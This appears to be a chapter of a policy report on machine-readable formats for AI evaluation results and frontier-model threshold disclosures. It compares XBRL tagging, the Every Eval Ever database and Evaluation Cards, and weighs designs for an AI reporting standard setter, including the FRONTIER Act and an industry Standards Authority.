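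### Box-ticking and blank boxes

The main objection to yes/no tags is that they reward companies for doing the minimum needed to answer yes. Fernhill might pay an outside firm to attack its systems for a month, while its competitor Dunmore pays a consultant to review its policies for an afternoon. Both can truthfully report that they use outside assessors. If analysts rank companies by the number of yes answers, the ranking gives Dunmore no reason to pay for a more thorough assessment.

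Supporters reply that fixed categories also reveal what companies leave out. Software can list every company that left a field blank, while a reader could easily miss the absence of one topic in a 200-page report. The Social Science Research Council used categories in this way when it sorted 7,856 company announcements about AI by the SEC's item numbers. Almost all concerned commercial matters such as deals and results, and risks rarely appeared. The categories were imperfect because many companies used a catch-all item for AI news.

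A blank field is informative only if companies must explicitly report "no". EFRAG's draft leaves out some yes/no elements when software can infer a "yes" from the presence of related text. This saves work, but when the text is missing, a reader can't tell whether the company means "no" or forgot the question. An AI format should require an explicit answer and put each yes/no tag around the text that supports it, so that anyone who doubts Dunmore's "yes" can click on it and read about the afternoon's review.

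### Two threshold judgements, marked up

The code below marks up two judgements from September 2026, OpenAI's on GPT-6 Astra and cybersecurity and Anthropic's on Claude Mythos 5.1 and biology. It paraphrases both statements and uses invented element names:

```
<ix:nonNumeric name="ai:ThresholdReachedFlag"
  contextRef="Astra_Cyber_Critical" format="ixt:booleantrue">GPT-6 Astra
  has reached Critical for cybersecurity.</ix:nonNumeric>

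<ix:nonNumeric name="ai:ThresholdReachedFlag"
  contextRef="Mythos_Bio_CB1" format="ixt:booleantrue">Claude Mythos 5.1
  has reached CB-1</ix:nonNumeric>
<ix:nonNumeric name="ai:ThresholdReachedFlag"
  contextRef="Mythos_Bio_CB2" format="ixt:booleanfalse">but has not
  reached CB-2.</ix:nonNumeric>
```

Anthropic's sentence needs two tags because it answers the question for two thresholds. The full markup would cover all five levels and add a date:

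| Level | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Whole note | The full assessment under its framework | The full assessment of biological risk |
| Passage | The reasons for the Critical rating | The reasons for the CB-1 and CB-2 judgements |
| Yes/no | Critical reached: yes | CB-1 reached: yes; CB-2 reached: no |
| Fixed list | Risk: cybersecurity; decided by: developer | Risk: biology; decided by: developer |
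| Number | Each test score in the passage | Each test score in the passage |
| Date of report | September 3, 2026 | September 1, 2026 |

A reader could now look up which models had reached a threshold, when their developers reported it and who made the decision. The format should also record the date of the decision, since a developer may decide weeks before it publishes. Identifying the decision-maker only as "Developer" is crude, but it would distinguish these two judgements from one made by an outside evaluator or a government.

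The reader could also search for cybersecurity judgements alone. Astra would appear in the results, but Anthropic's statement that its model has the strongest cyber abilities of any it has made cannot be tagged as a yes or a no. If the field were required, Anthropic would have to choose an answer such as "reached", "not reached" or "no threshold for this risk". The list should also include "not ruled out". When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards without determining that the model had crossed the threshold for them, so either "reached" or "not reached" would have misled readers.

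The tags do not make the thresholds comparable. A search would show one "yes" for Astra and one for Mythos 5.1, although Critical is the top of OpenAI's scale and CB-1 is the lower of Anthropic's two biology thresholds. Counting yes answers would be worse, because a developer that split one threshold into three could report more of them without its model being more dangerous.

XBRL can at least show readers the definitions. The ISSB encourages companies to use links that connect a fact to the text that explains it. OpenAI could link its "yes" to the definition of Critical in its framework, and Anthropic could do the same for CB-1. The links should point to a particular version of each framework, since developers revise their definitions.

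A tag also can't measure how strong an argument is. A developer that ran months of expert trials and one that ran a single quiz could both report "not reached". Tagging passages would make their reasons easier to compare, but someone would still have to read and judge them. The most useful passage to tag may be the developer's account of what evidence would have changed its conclusion, which STREAM asks for. A developer could answer vaguely, but readers could compare its answer with those of its competitors.

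## Machine-readable formats for AI evaluation results

The test scores in a safety report also need labels and a record of how the tester got them. In 2023, readers found that Meta's LLaMA 65B had two published scores on the same general-knowledge test, 63.7 and 48.8. The evaluators had used different harnesses, the programs that put questions to a model and grade its answers. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites this case as a reason for a shared format.

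Every Eval Ever is a format for evaluation results and a public database of them. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from universities and companies, launched it in February 2026. Contributors can also send a score to the model's page on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, with a link to the full record (EvalEval Coalition, *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*).

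### What a record contains

Each record is a JSON file, a plain-text list of named fields. It covers four subjects:

- the source, including who ran the test and whether that was the model's developer
- the model, and the service or software that ran it
- the settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are
- the results, with the scale and whether a high score is good or bad

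A companion file can hold every question and answer. Batzner and colleagues used such files to compare official results for three older models with their own reruns. In one test, the official record showed that a model had scored zero because it returned blank answers, which the average score alone would not have revealed. The rerun produced real answers.

Converters translate the output of three widely used harnesses into the format, and volunteers have added converters for public leaderboards. A program then checks that each record has the required fields. Nobody can overwrite a record once the database accepts it, so corrections appear separately and both LLaMA scores remain visible.

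Most settings are optional because the project wanted to include old results whose settings nobody had published. By May 2026 the database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, but many fields were empty. Averaged across the 31 source formats, only 23% of results included the temperature and 30% included the number of questions or samples. About 71% of the results came through alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, and papers often leave out settings.

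Optional fields make sense for a library of old results. A rule for new safety reports can be stricter, because the developer knows the settings when it runs the test.

### One record and one XBRL fact

The record below is shortened from an example that Reuel and colleagues reproduce. The software company Writer tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, on a set of difficult science questions called GPQA Diamond.

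```
{
  "source_metadata": {
    "source_organization_name": "Writer, Inc.",
    "evaluator_relationship": "third_party" },
  "eval_library": { "name": "wasp", "version": "0.3.0" },
  "model_info": { "id": "moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Thinking" },
  "evaluation_results": [ {
    "evaluation_name": "GPQA Diamond",
    "source_data": { "hf_repo": "reasoningMIA/gpqa_diamond" },
    "metric_config": { "metric_id": "accuracy",
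      "lower_is_better": false, "min_score": 0.0, "max_score": 1.0 },
    "score_details": { "score": 0.8434 },
    "evaluation_timestamp": "2026-04-18T08:11:09Z" } ]
}
```

XBRL facts can also take the form of JSON. Following the pattern in XBRL International's *xBRL-JSON tutorial*, the 2025 revenue of Fernhill, the hypothetical company from earlier sections, would look like this:

```
"f1": {
  "value": "4250000000",
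  "decimals": -6,
  "dimensions": {
    "concept": "us-gaap:Revenues",
    "entity": "cik:0009999999",
    "period": "2025-01-01T00:00:00/2026-01-01T00:00:00",
    "unit": "iso4217:USD" }
}
```

| Part | Fernhill's revenue | Kimi's score |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | A dictionary element with an official definition | A test name, a link to the questions and a metric |
| Whose figure it is | The company's SEC number | The model's name, in a standard pattern |
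| Time | The period covered | The date of the test (optional) |
| Scale | US dollars | 0 to 1, higher is better |
| Precision | To the nearest million | Margin of error (optional, and missing here) |
| Who measured it | The company itself | Writer, a third party |

The AI record shows more clearly than the financial filing who made the measurement. Fernhill always reports its own revenue, but a model's score may come from its developer, a competitor or a university.

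The XBRL fact is more firmly defined than the AI record because `Revenues` points to a dictionary entry that the FASB maintains. The AI record points to one user's upload of the questions, while the database's description of the benchmark links to a different upload. The record doesn't show whether the two uploads contain the same questions.

The missing margin of error also matters. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so Kimi answered 167 correctly. If the 198 are a sample of similar questions the test could have included, the margin is about five percentage points either way, so a model that scored 81% might be just as good.

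XBRL treats the conditions of a measurement as part of the fact. XBRL International's *xBRL-JSON design 1.0* gives an example in which a company adds its own dimension for region. An AI taxonomy could make the number of attempts a dimension too, so that a search for single-attempt scores would never return a five-attempt score. Every Eval Ever stores the number of attempts as an optional setting beside the score. Version 0.2.0 of its schema, on Hugging Face, sets this field to one by default. If the hypothetical developer Osprey left the field blank, a program that applied the default would treat its five-attempt score of 69% as a single-attempt score.

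### Free-form fields and unsettled definitions

When the schema has no field for something, contributors can put it under `additional_details` with any name and value. The web-publishing project Drupal, for example, plans to store its own metadata there. `additional_details` serves the same purpose as XBRL's custom elements but has even less structure, since contributors don't have to define a new field or link it to a standard one.

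Even the standard fields are not fully settled. The EvalEval Coalition's July 2026 *Review summary* lists 79 open comments on the schema. One reviewer pointed out that software can't distinguish an average over a group of tests from the score on a single test. Others disagreed about how to describe the evaluator's relationship to the model when a website republishes someone else's result.

Metric names can also mislead. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Batzner and colleagues show that the same test of Llama-2-7B gives 5.47 when the evaluator averages over tokens (the word fragments that models process) and 8.79 when averaging over words. A shared format reveals this difference only if contributors record which method they used.

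### How Evaluation Cards organises the results

Evaluation Cards, which Reuel and colleagues released in June 2026, combines the Every Eval Ever database with descriptions of benchmarks and models. It gives each score a path from a broad family of tests down to a single metric. A claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on "MATH", for instance, becomes:

```
MATH family > Artificial Analysis > MATH-500 > advanced math > accuracy
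```

Artificial Analysis publishes a collection that includes the MATH-500 benchmark, and "advanced math" is a subset of that benchmark's questions. The path prevents a reader from comparing the subset's score with a score for all of MATH-500.

The software must first identify which names refer to the same thing. One model might appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". The software looks for an exact match in a list of known names, then tries again ignoring capitals and punctuation, then removes a few known endings. It keeps any name it still can't match and flags it for a person to review.

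In a check of 200 names of each type, the software was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. If it merges two different benchmarks, their scores will seem to conflict, and if it splits one benchmark in two, a reader may miss an independent result. XBRL mostly avoids this guesswork by having each company choose an element when it files. An AI standard setter could do the same by giving every test an official identifier.

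Evaluation Cards then computes four signals:

| Signal | What the software checks |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the result includes the temperature and the limit on answer length, plus details of the test set-up for agents |
| Completeness | How many of 28 fields about the benchmark and its results have an entry |
| Provenance | Whether the developer, an outsider or both reported the score, and what risks people associate with the benchmark |
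| Comparability | Whether scores for the same model and metric differ by more than 5% of the scale |

Researchers see the names of the missing fields. Other readers can choose a plain-language summary, with explanations such as "nobody documented how the tester prompted the model."

### What the audit found

Reuel and colleagues applied these signals to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. The earlier figure of 96.5% for results that lacked a basic setting is a share of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, developers supplied none of the basic settings, while outsiders supplied 16.6% of them on average.

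The 96.5% figure is a rough measure. Some reasoning models don't let users set the temperature, so leaving it blank may do no harm. But a result can pass with only two settings filled in, even if it leaves out the prompt.

Median completeness was 10.7%, or about three of the 28 fields. Most of the fields come from a description that another program writes for each benchmark, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% and the rest 11%. A benchmark may therefore have scored low only because the program hadn't processed it yet, even if its designers had documented it well.

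More worryingly, independent checks were rare. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. Several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model in just 181 cases, and in 51.9% of those their scores differed by more than 5% of the scale. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, for example, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

Some of these disagreements may not be real. One organisation reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on a knowledge test and another reported 61.8%, but Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so they may have tested different models. The 181 cases are also too few to show how often scores would differ if outsiders repeated every test.

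The sample covers only language models and overrepresents English-language tests and leading models. It also omits results that nobody has contributed or collected automatically, which probably include many of those in system cards and certainly include private tests that developers never publish. Only 0.8% of the results on safety benchmarks came from developers alone, but this doesn't show that outsiders check most safety testing, because the database would not include a developer's secret test of biological knowledge.

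Reusing results from the database could also save researchers money. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports the project team's estimate that repeating the tests behind those results would cost up to $370,000. IBM helps lead the project.

### What a safety report needs besides scores

Neither format was built for safety reports, and both lack fields that such a report would need:

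- Safeguards: the record should show whether content filters were on during the test.
- Thresholds: readers need to know whether the developer thinks the result crosses a line in its safety framework. Reuel and colleagues left such judgements out because the right line depends on the law and on how people use the model.
- Versions: a developer may test an early version and keep training it before release.
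- Redactions: a blank field could mean that the evaluator forgot a setting, never knew it or chose to hide it.
- Sign-off: someone at the company should confirm that the record is accurate, as a listed company's chief executive and finance chief do for its annual report.

A disclosure rule would need more than these fields. OpenAI's June 2026 plan for federal regulation would require developers to publish transparency reports, but Khan points out that the developer would both write the report and decide what to leave out. The proposed yearly audit would check whether the company followed its own framework, not whether the report was complete. Khan wants a rule to settle which fields a report must contain and in how much detail, when it is due, where the developer files it, and who decides disputes over redactions. A regulator should also receive a confidential, unredacted copy.

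In financial reporting, the FASB and the SEC decide what companies must report, and the SEC sets the deadlines. Companies file through EDGAR, and SEC staff can challenge a request to keep information confidential. Under California's law, AI developers publish their reports on their own websites and make their own redactions.

Anthropic now falls under both systems. It became a listed company in November 2026, so it must tag the financial statements in its quarterly and annual reports. It will also have to tag the disclosures in its annual report about how it manages cyberattacks against it. No equivalent rule covers its system cards, which describe how well its models can carry out cyberattacks. The closest is Illinois's requirement for machine-readable risk summaries.

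### A minimal record for one safety test

A safety record could reuse Every Eval Ever's fields for the score and add the missing ones. Here is a sketch for Osprey's test of whether its model can find faults in virology procedures:

```
{
  "developer": "Osprey",
  "test": "virology-faults/v2",
  "questions": 100,
  "model_tested": "osprey-5-preview",
  "model_released": "osprey-5",
  "changed_after_test": "Six more weeks of training",
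  "common_score": { "value": 0.41, "attempts": 1, "tools": "none",
    "safeguards": "off", "prompt_trials": "two weeks" },
  "best_score": { "value": 0.69, "attempts": 5,
    "tools": "paper search", "safeguards": "off" },
  "threshold": { "name": "Bio-High", "status": "not reached",
    "definition": "Osprey framework 3.1, page 12" },
  "withheld": [ { "field": "sample_question",
    "reason": "public safety",
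    "seen_by": "UK AI Security Institute" } ],
  "signed_by": "Chief executive",
  "signed_on": "2027-02-26"
}
```

Developers must fill in every field, but they can answer "not tested" or "withheld" if they give a reason. The rule requires the common score to be measured with one attempt per question, no tools and no safeguards. Developers choose their own conditions for the best score.

Osprey's competitor Larch files a record for the same test, and software compares them:

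| Field | Larch | Osprey | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Version 2, 100 questions | Version 2, 100 questions | Same test |
| Common score | 58% | 41% | Larch is 17 points higher |
| Best score | 63%, one attempt | 69%, five attempts | Not comparable |
| Version tested | The released model | An earlier version | Warning about Osprey |
| Threshold | Reached | Not reached | Different definitions, so show both |
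| Withheld | Sample question | Sample question | An outside institute has seen both |

Osprey has the higher best score, but Larch's model did better under the same conditions. The margin of error for the difference is:

1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42/100 + 0.41 × 0.59/100) ≈ 0.14

Larch's lead is therefore 17 points, give or take 14. Its model is probably better at this task, but the test is too short to show by how much. A regulator with both models' answers to every question could compare them more precisely, because it would know which questions both models answered correctly.

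A developer could deliberately prompt its model poorly to keep the common score low, and the software can't detect this. An outside tester could check for it by running the same questions with its own prompts.

The warning about Osprey's version is easier to deal with. Six weeks of extra training could have made the model much better at virology, so the 41% may be out of date. The standard setter could require developers to repeat the common test on the version they release. The test has 100 questions with one attempt at each, so repeating it should take hours.

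## Proposals for an AI standard setter

No organisation can yet make Osprey repeat its virology test on the model it releases. Several proposals would create such an organisation, but the debate about them tends to confuse three designs. A standard setter, such as the FASB, writes rules and leaves enforcement to others. A self-regulatory organisation (SRO), such as FINRA for American brokers, writes rules for its own industry and punishes firms that break them, under a regulator's supervision. A government office can do both jobs directly, as in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House of Representatives bill to oversee frontier AI.

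### Three designs

| | FASB | FINRA | FRONTIER Act office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers | Writes reporting rules | Writes conduct rules, inspects brokers, fines and expels them | Writes rules and licenses outside assessors |
| Funding | Compulsory fee on listed companies | Fees and fines from brokers | Congress, plus a registration fee |
| Who decides | Seven full-time members | A board of industry and public members | One official, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints |
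| Check on it | The SEC can overrule or replace it | The SEC approves its rules and hears appeals | Courts, Congress and public comment |

Suppose a rule requires a single-attempt score, and Osprey passes off its five-attempt score as a single-attempt score. A body like the FASB could clarify the rule but would need a regulator to act against Osprey. A body like FINRA could demand the test records, fine Osprey and eventually expel it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the US Attorney General could sue Osprey for a penalty.

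Brokers fear expulsion from FINRA because federal law requires most firms that trade securities for the public to belong to it, so an expelled firm loses its business. An AI developer that left a voluntary body would lose little more than that body's endorsement.

A body that both writes and enforces rules may prefer ones that are easy to police, such as a filing deadline, over ones that need judgement, such as a requirement that developers try hard enough to draw out their models' abilities. The FASB can write rules that need judgement because auditors and the SEC handle the resulting disputes.

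### Who has proposed what

O'Reilly's 2023 call for an AI equivalent of GAAP fits the FASB design. By 2025, however, his disclosure project at the Social Science Research Council was questioning the idea of a common language.

In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), David Manheim and colleagues proposed a permanent board to set standards for AI audits. They argued that issuing standards one by one could do harm, because AI changes so fast that developers would face inconsistent and outdated documents. The board would keep the standards current, and they would cover how a developer builds a model as well as the finished product. The board's job would be closer to the PCAOB's than to the FASB's, since it would tell auditors how to check a developer. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that both the standard setter and the auditors should be independent.

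The companies' own proposals tend to resemble FINRA. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a standards body in July 2026, and days later press reports described a version that the SEC would supervise. On September 15 OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The Information reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* that the three had been talking before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly urged companies to coordinate on testing and auditing.

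*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that by late September the three companies' plan was called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and was modeled on FINRA. But The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies meant to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

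Without a government supervisor, the Authority would lack members that cannot realistically leave and an agency that can reject its rules, both of which make FINRA effective. It would then resemble the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported body that identifies best practices and supports standards development. It could still be useful, because three companies that agreed to publish one common score could start within weeks, without waiting for a law. They could also sign contracts that let the Authority fine them, although each could presumably leave when its contract ended.

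The White House has preferred voluntary commitments too. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an accord that President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed on September 29. Participating companies promised internal controls, oversight teams, independent external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

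California went further in the same month, with laws that set up state systems to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors. In October Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill under which evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess frontier models, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, partly because the government would need a court order to block a model. Anthropic said it would reconsider the draft's risk thresholds and change its language on overriding state laws.

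The accord, the California laws and Anthropic's draft all provide for people to check developers, but none clearly assigns anyone to write common reporting rules for those checks. One auditor could therefore properly approve Larch's single attempt while another properly approved Osprey's five.

### What the FRONTIER Act would do

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on July 23, 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules. Larger developers would have more duties, and each row of the table adds to the duties in the row above.

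| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has started training a model that uses more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model; report serious incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly auditor; register |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier, who reports at least every six months |

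The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and would have to review them every year. The requirements must cover how a developer identifies its risk thresholds, but the bill refers to thresholds "utilized by such developer" and doesn't tell the Under Secretary to set common ones. OpenAI could probably keep its Critical threshold and Anthropic its CB-2 threshold, unless the Under Secretary used the power to set minimums to require common thresholds.

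The required contents of safety reports closely follow the state laws. The important clause for comparability provides that the Under Secretary "may" set the "approaches, formats, and procedures" for reports. Read broadly, "approaches" could include test conditions such as the number of attempts and the tools a model gets, but on a narrow reading the clause covers little more than file types and filing instructions. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls the rulemaking authority "narrow", and a developer fighting a rule on test conditions would certainly quote that.

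The bill requires machine-readable "summaries", but the subsection describes a report and doesn't define the summaries, which could be the whole report or only a few paragraphs of it. Congress could fix this in a sentence or two by telling the Under Secretary to set a format for every test result and to require that it include the test conditions.

Verification has a similar gap, because each organisation that wants a licence would propose its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the Under Secretary would decide whether they were adequate. Larch's verifier might use a 100-question virology test and Osprey's a laboratory trial with novices. Both verifiers could get licences, but nobody could compare their results. Verifiers would also have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and honest experts could easily disagree about that. The Under Secretary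 must set minimum requirements for assessments, which could include a common core of tests, but the bill doesn't require one.

The bill is stronger on redactions. A developer that redacts its safety report must send the Under Secretary the full text, one of the provisions Khan found missing from OpenAI's plan. Officials could also request a 30-day review of redactions they thought too broad, but only those in the verifiers' reports.

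The penalties are heavier than California's. A violation costs up to $1 million for each day it continues, so a report published 30 days late could cost $30 million. The specific penalty for not paying the fee is $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year. The fee covers only the cost of running the register of large developers, so the rest of the office's money would come from Congress. A legislator who disliked a rule on test conditions could try to cut funding for the staff who wrote it.

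The bill would also stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The first area explicitly includes the "results, methodologies, benchmarks, or thresholds" of tests. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. If the Under Secretary never used the optional power over reports, New York's new AI office still could not require developers to state the number of attempts. One federal rule would be better for readers than several state ones, but the bill could leave readers with no rule at all, which would be worse than either. A safer version would override state reporting rules only after a federal format had taken effect.

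In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the bill since the day it was introduced and referred to two House committees. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by September 17. If a bill hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

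Democrats will then control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) says the shape of any AI legislation is still unclear. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected Speaker, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their committees' authority. Separately, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former SEC chairman, promised in early October to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

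### Whether the tests are ready

Critics of an AI standard setter can fairly say that accountants had practiced bookkeeping for centuries before the FASB existed. AI researchers' estimates of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete still differ more than twentyfold. If a board chose the wrong test, developers would spend money on it and readers would trust it.

This is a good argument against common risk ratings, and it probably rules them out for several years. It is a much weaker argument against disclosure rules, because a developer knows how many attempts it allowed on a test even when the test is immature. Common reporting can also help a measurement mature, as the stock option footnotes of 1995 did by giving investors estimates to compare.

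Rules could also lock in bad tests. Once a regulation names a test, replacing that test can take longer than the ten weeks or so between some model releases, and companies that have paid for the equipment have a reason to defend it. The board could instead put reporting conditions in the rule and keep the tests on a separate list, with an expiry date for each.

It could also retire a test when scores get too high to separate models. Suppose one model gets 90% on a 100-question test and another gets 95%. The margin of error for the difference is:

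1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10/100 + 0.95 × 0.05/100) ≈ 0.07

The gap between the models' scores is five points and the margin of error is seven, so the test can no longer show which model is better. A rule could remove a test from the list once models from two developers had scored above 90%, though the board might keep an easy test for a while to check that smaller models hadn't caught up.

The permanent board that Manheim and colleagues propose would suit this work. A government office would find it harder, because federal agencies that adopt a private body's standard normally adopt one particular edition and need a new approval for each revision. The SEC avoids this because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act lets it recognise the FASB itself, and so accept the standards the FASB later issues. The FRONTIER Act has no such clause. Adding one would let the Under Secretary recognise an independent board, leave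 the board to update the list, and step in when the board went wrong.

### Five companies and their rule writer

A private board may seem needlessly slow and expensive when there are only about five developers to cover. An official could invite all of them to one meeting and settle the reporting format in a month. Khan's point that government testing might be quicker to set up for so few companies supports this view. Another argument against a board is that funding it by a levy on five companies would give each of them real power over its budget.

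The American nuclear industry is some evidence that a small industry can police itself. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a few dozen electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. They took it seriously because an accident at one company could close every company's reactors, and because a government regulator backed it. AI developers have a similar interest in preventing one another's accidents. But the institute keeps its plant ratings confidential, which helps managers speak frankly but means outside readers can't use the ratings to compare plants. An AI body on this model might make developers safer without making their reports comparable.

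The number of developers matters more for deciding who pays for the standard setter than for deciding who writes its rules. Even if only five companies file reports, those reports have thousands of potential readers, who need someone to argue for the fields that developers would rather leave out. That is difficult for an official who also needs the developers' cooperation on security. If Congress wants a private board, it should charge others besides the five companies whose reports the board would govern.

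Industry control is a bigger problem for the Standards Authority, as FINRA's history shows. In 1996 the SEC took action against FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, for failing to police dealers who coordinated the prices they quoted on the Nasdaq market. Reforms then gave the public a majority on the board. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that FINRA has now asked the SEC to let industry representatives hold the majority. The SEC can refuse, but nobody outside the three companies could stop the Authority from making the same change.

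Developers know the tests best, and they argue that a board without them would write rules nobody could follow. That is a good reason to ask them to draft and comment on rules, and to give one or two seats to their former employees, but not to give them control of the final vote. The FASB's safeguards against capture by the experts it relies on would also be useful here.

A body run by competitors also faces a legal risk. In September four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. An agreement on how to report test scores is easier to defend than one on how fast to build models, because it gives customers more information and doesn't limit what anyone sells. The Authority would be wise to keep the two subjects separate.

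### The constitutional challenge

American courts distrust laws that let private groups govern others. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that allowed most of the coal industry to set wages and hours for the rest. Four years later it upheld a revised law because private boards only proposed prices and a government commission could change them. The legality of an AI standard setter therefore depends on whether a public agency makes the final decision on its standards.

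FINRA has faced this objection. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a broker, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court did not abolish FINRA or forbid its other work. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy programme in which a private non-profit estimates how much money is needed. The Court upheld it because the Federal Communications Commission makes the decision.

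An AI body that only wrote reporting rules would be fairly safe from legal challenge if an agency could reject or replace them. A body that could bar a company from selling its model would need the government to review each order before it took effect. The Standards Authority, as reported, would carry little legal risk because the companies would bind only themselves. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers should be safe too, because they only report on developers and refer emergencies to the Commerce Secretary, who alone can suspend a model.

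Public offices have a different constitutional weakness. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the double protection against dismissal that Congress had given members of the PCAOB, which counts as part of the government for this purpose. Congress therefore has limited freedom to shield an AI official from the president. The FRONTIER Act includes no such shield, and a Commerce Secretary who disliked a rule could presumably replace the Under Secretary. A private board is harder for a president to control. The FASB chair's term, for example, runs past the president's.

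Developers could also argue that a reporting rule violates the First Amendment by forcing them to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define categories such as hate speech. Business groups use the same argument against California's climate-risk law, which the same court has suspended. An AI rule that required only facts, such as the number of attempts or whether filters were on, would be easier to defend than one that made a developer declare its model "dangerous", and those facts are also the most useful disclosures for readers.

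### Acceptance abroad

A standard used only in the United States would leave European readers with the EU Code's formats and American readers with another. Regulators abroad have little reason to adopt rules from a body run by three American companies, and they would probably ask who pays for it, as the SEC does about the IFRS Foundation. It would help to give foreign authorities seats on an oversight panel, like the foundation's Monitoring Board, and to keep the first standard narrow. The EU's AI Office could accept a common list of test conditions without accepting anyone's view of how much risk is tolerable.

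Including Chinese developers is harder, because neither government is likely to let the other's board decide what its developers disclose. But many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. A standard setter could ask an outside tester to run the common tests on those models and publish the scores in the same format, with the tester named as the source. Readers would still not learn how the developer tested its own model or what it did with stronger versions it never released.
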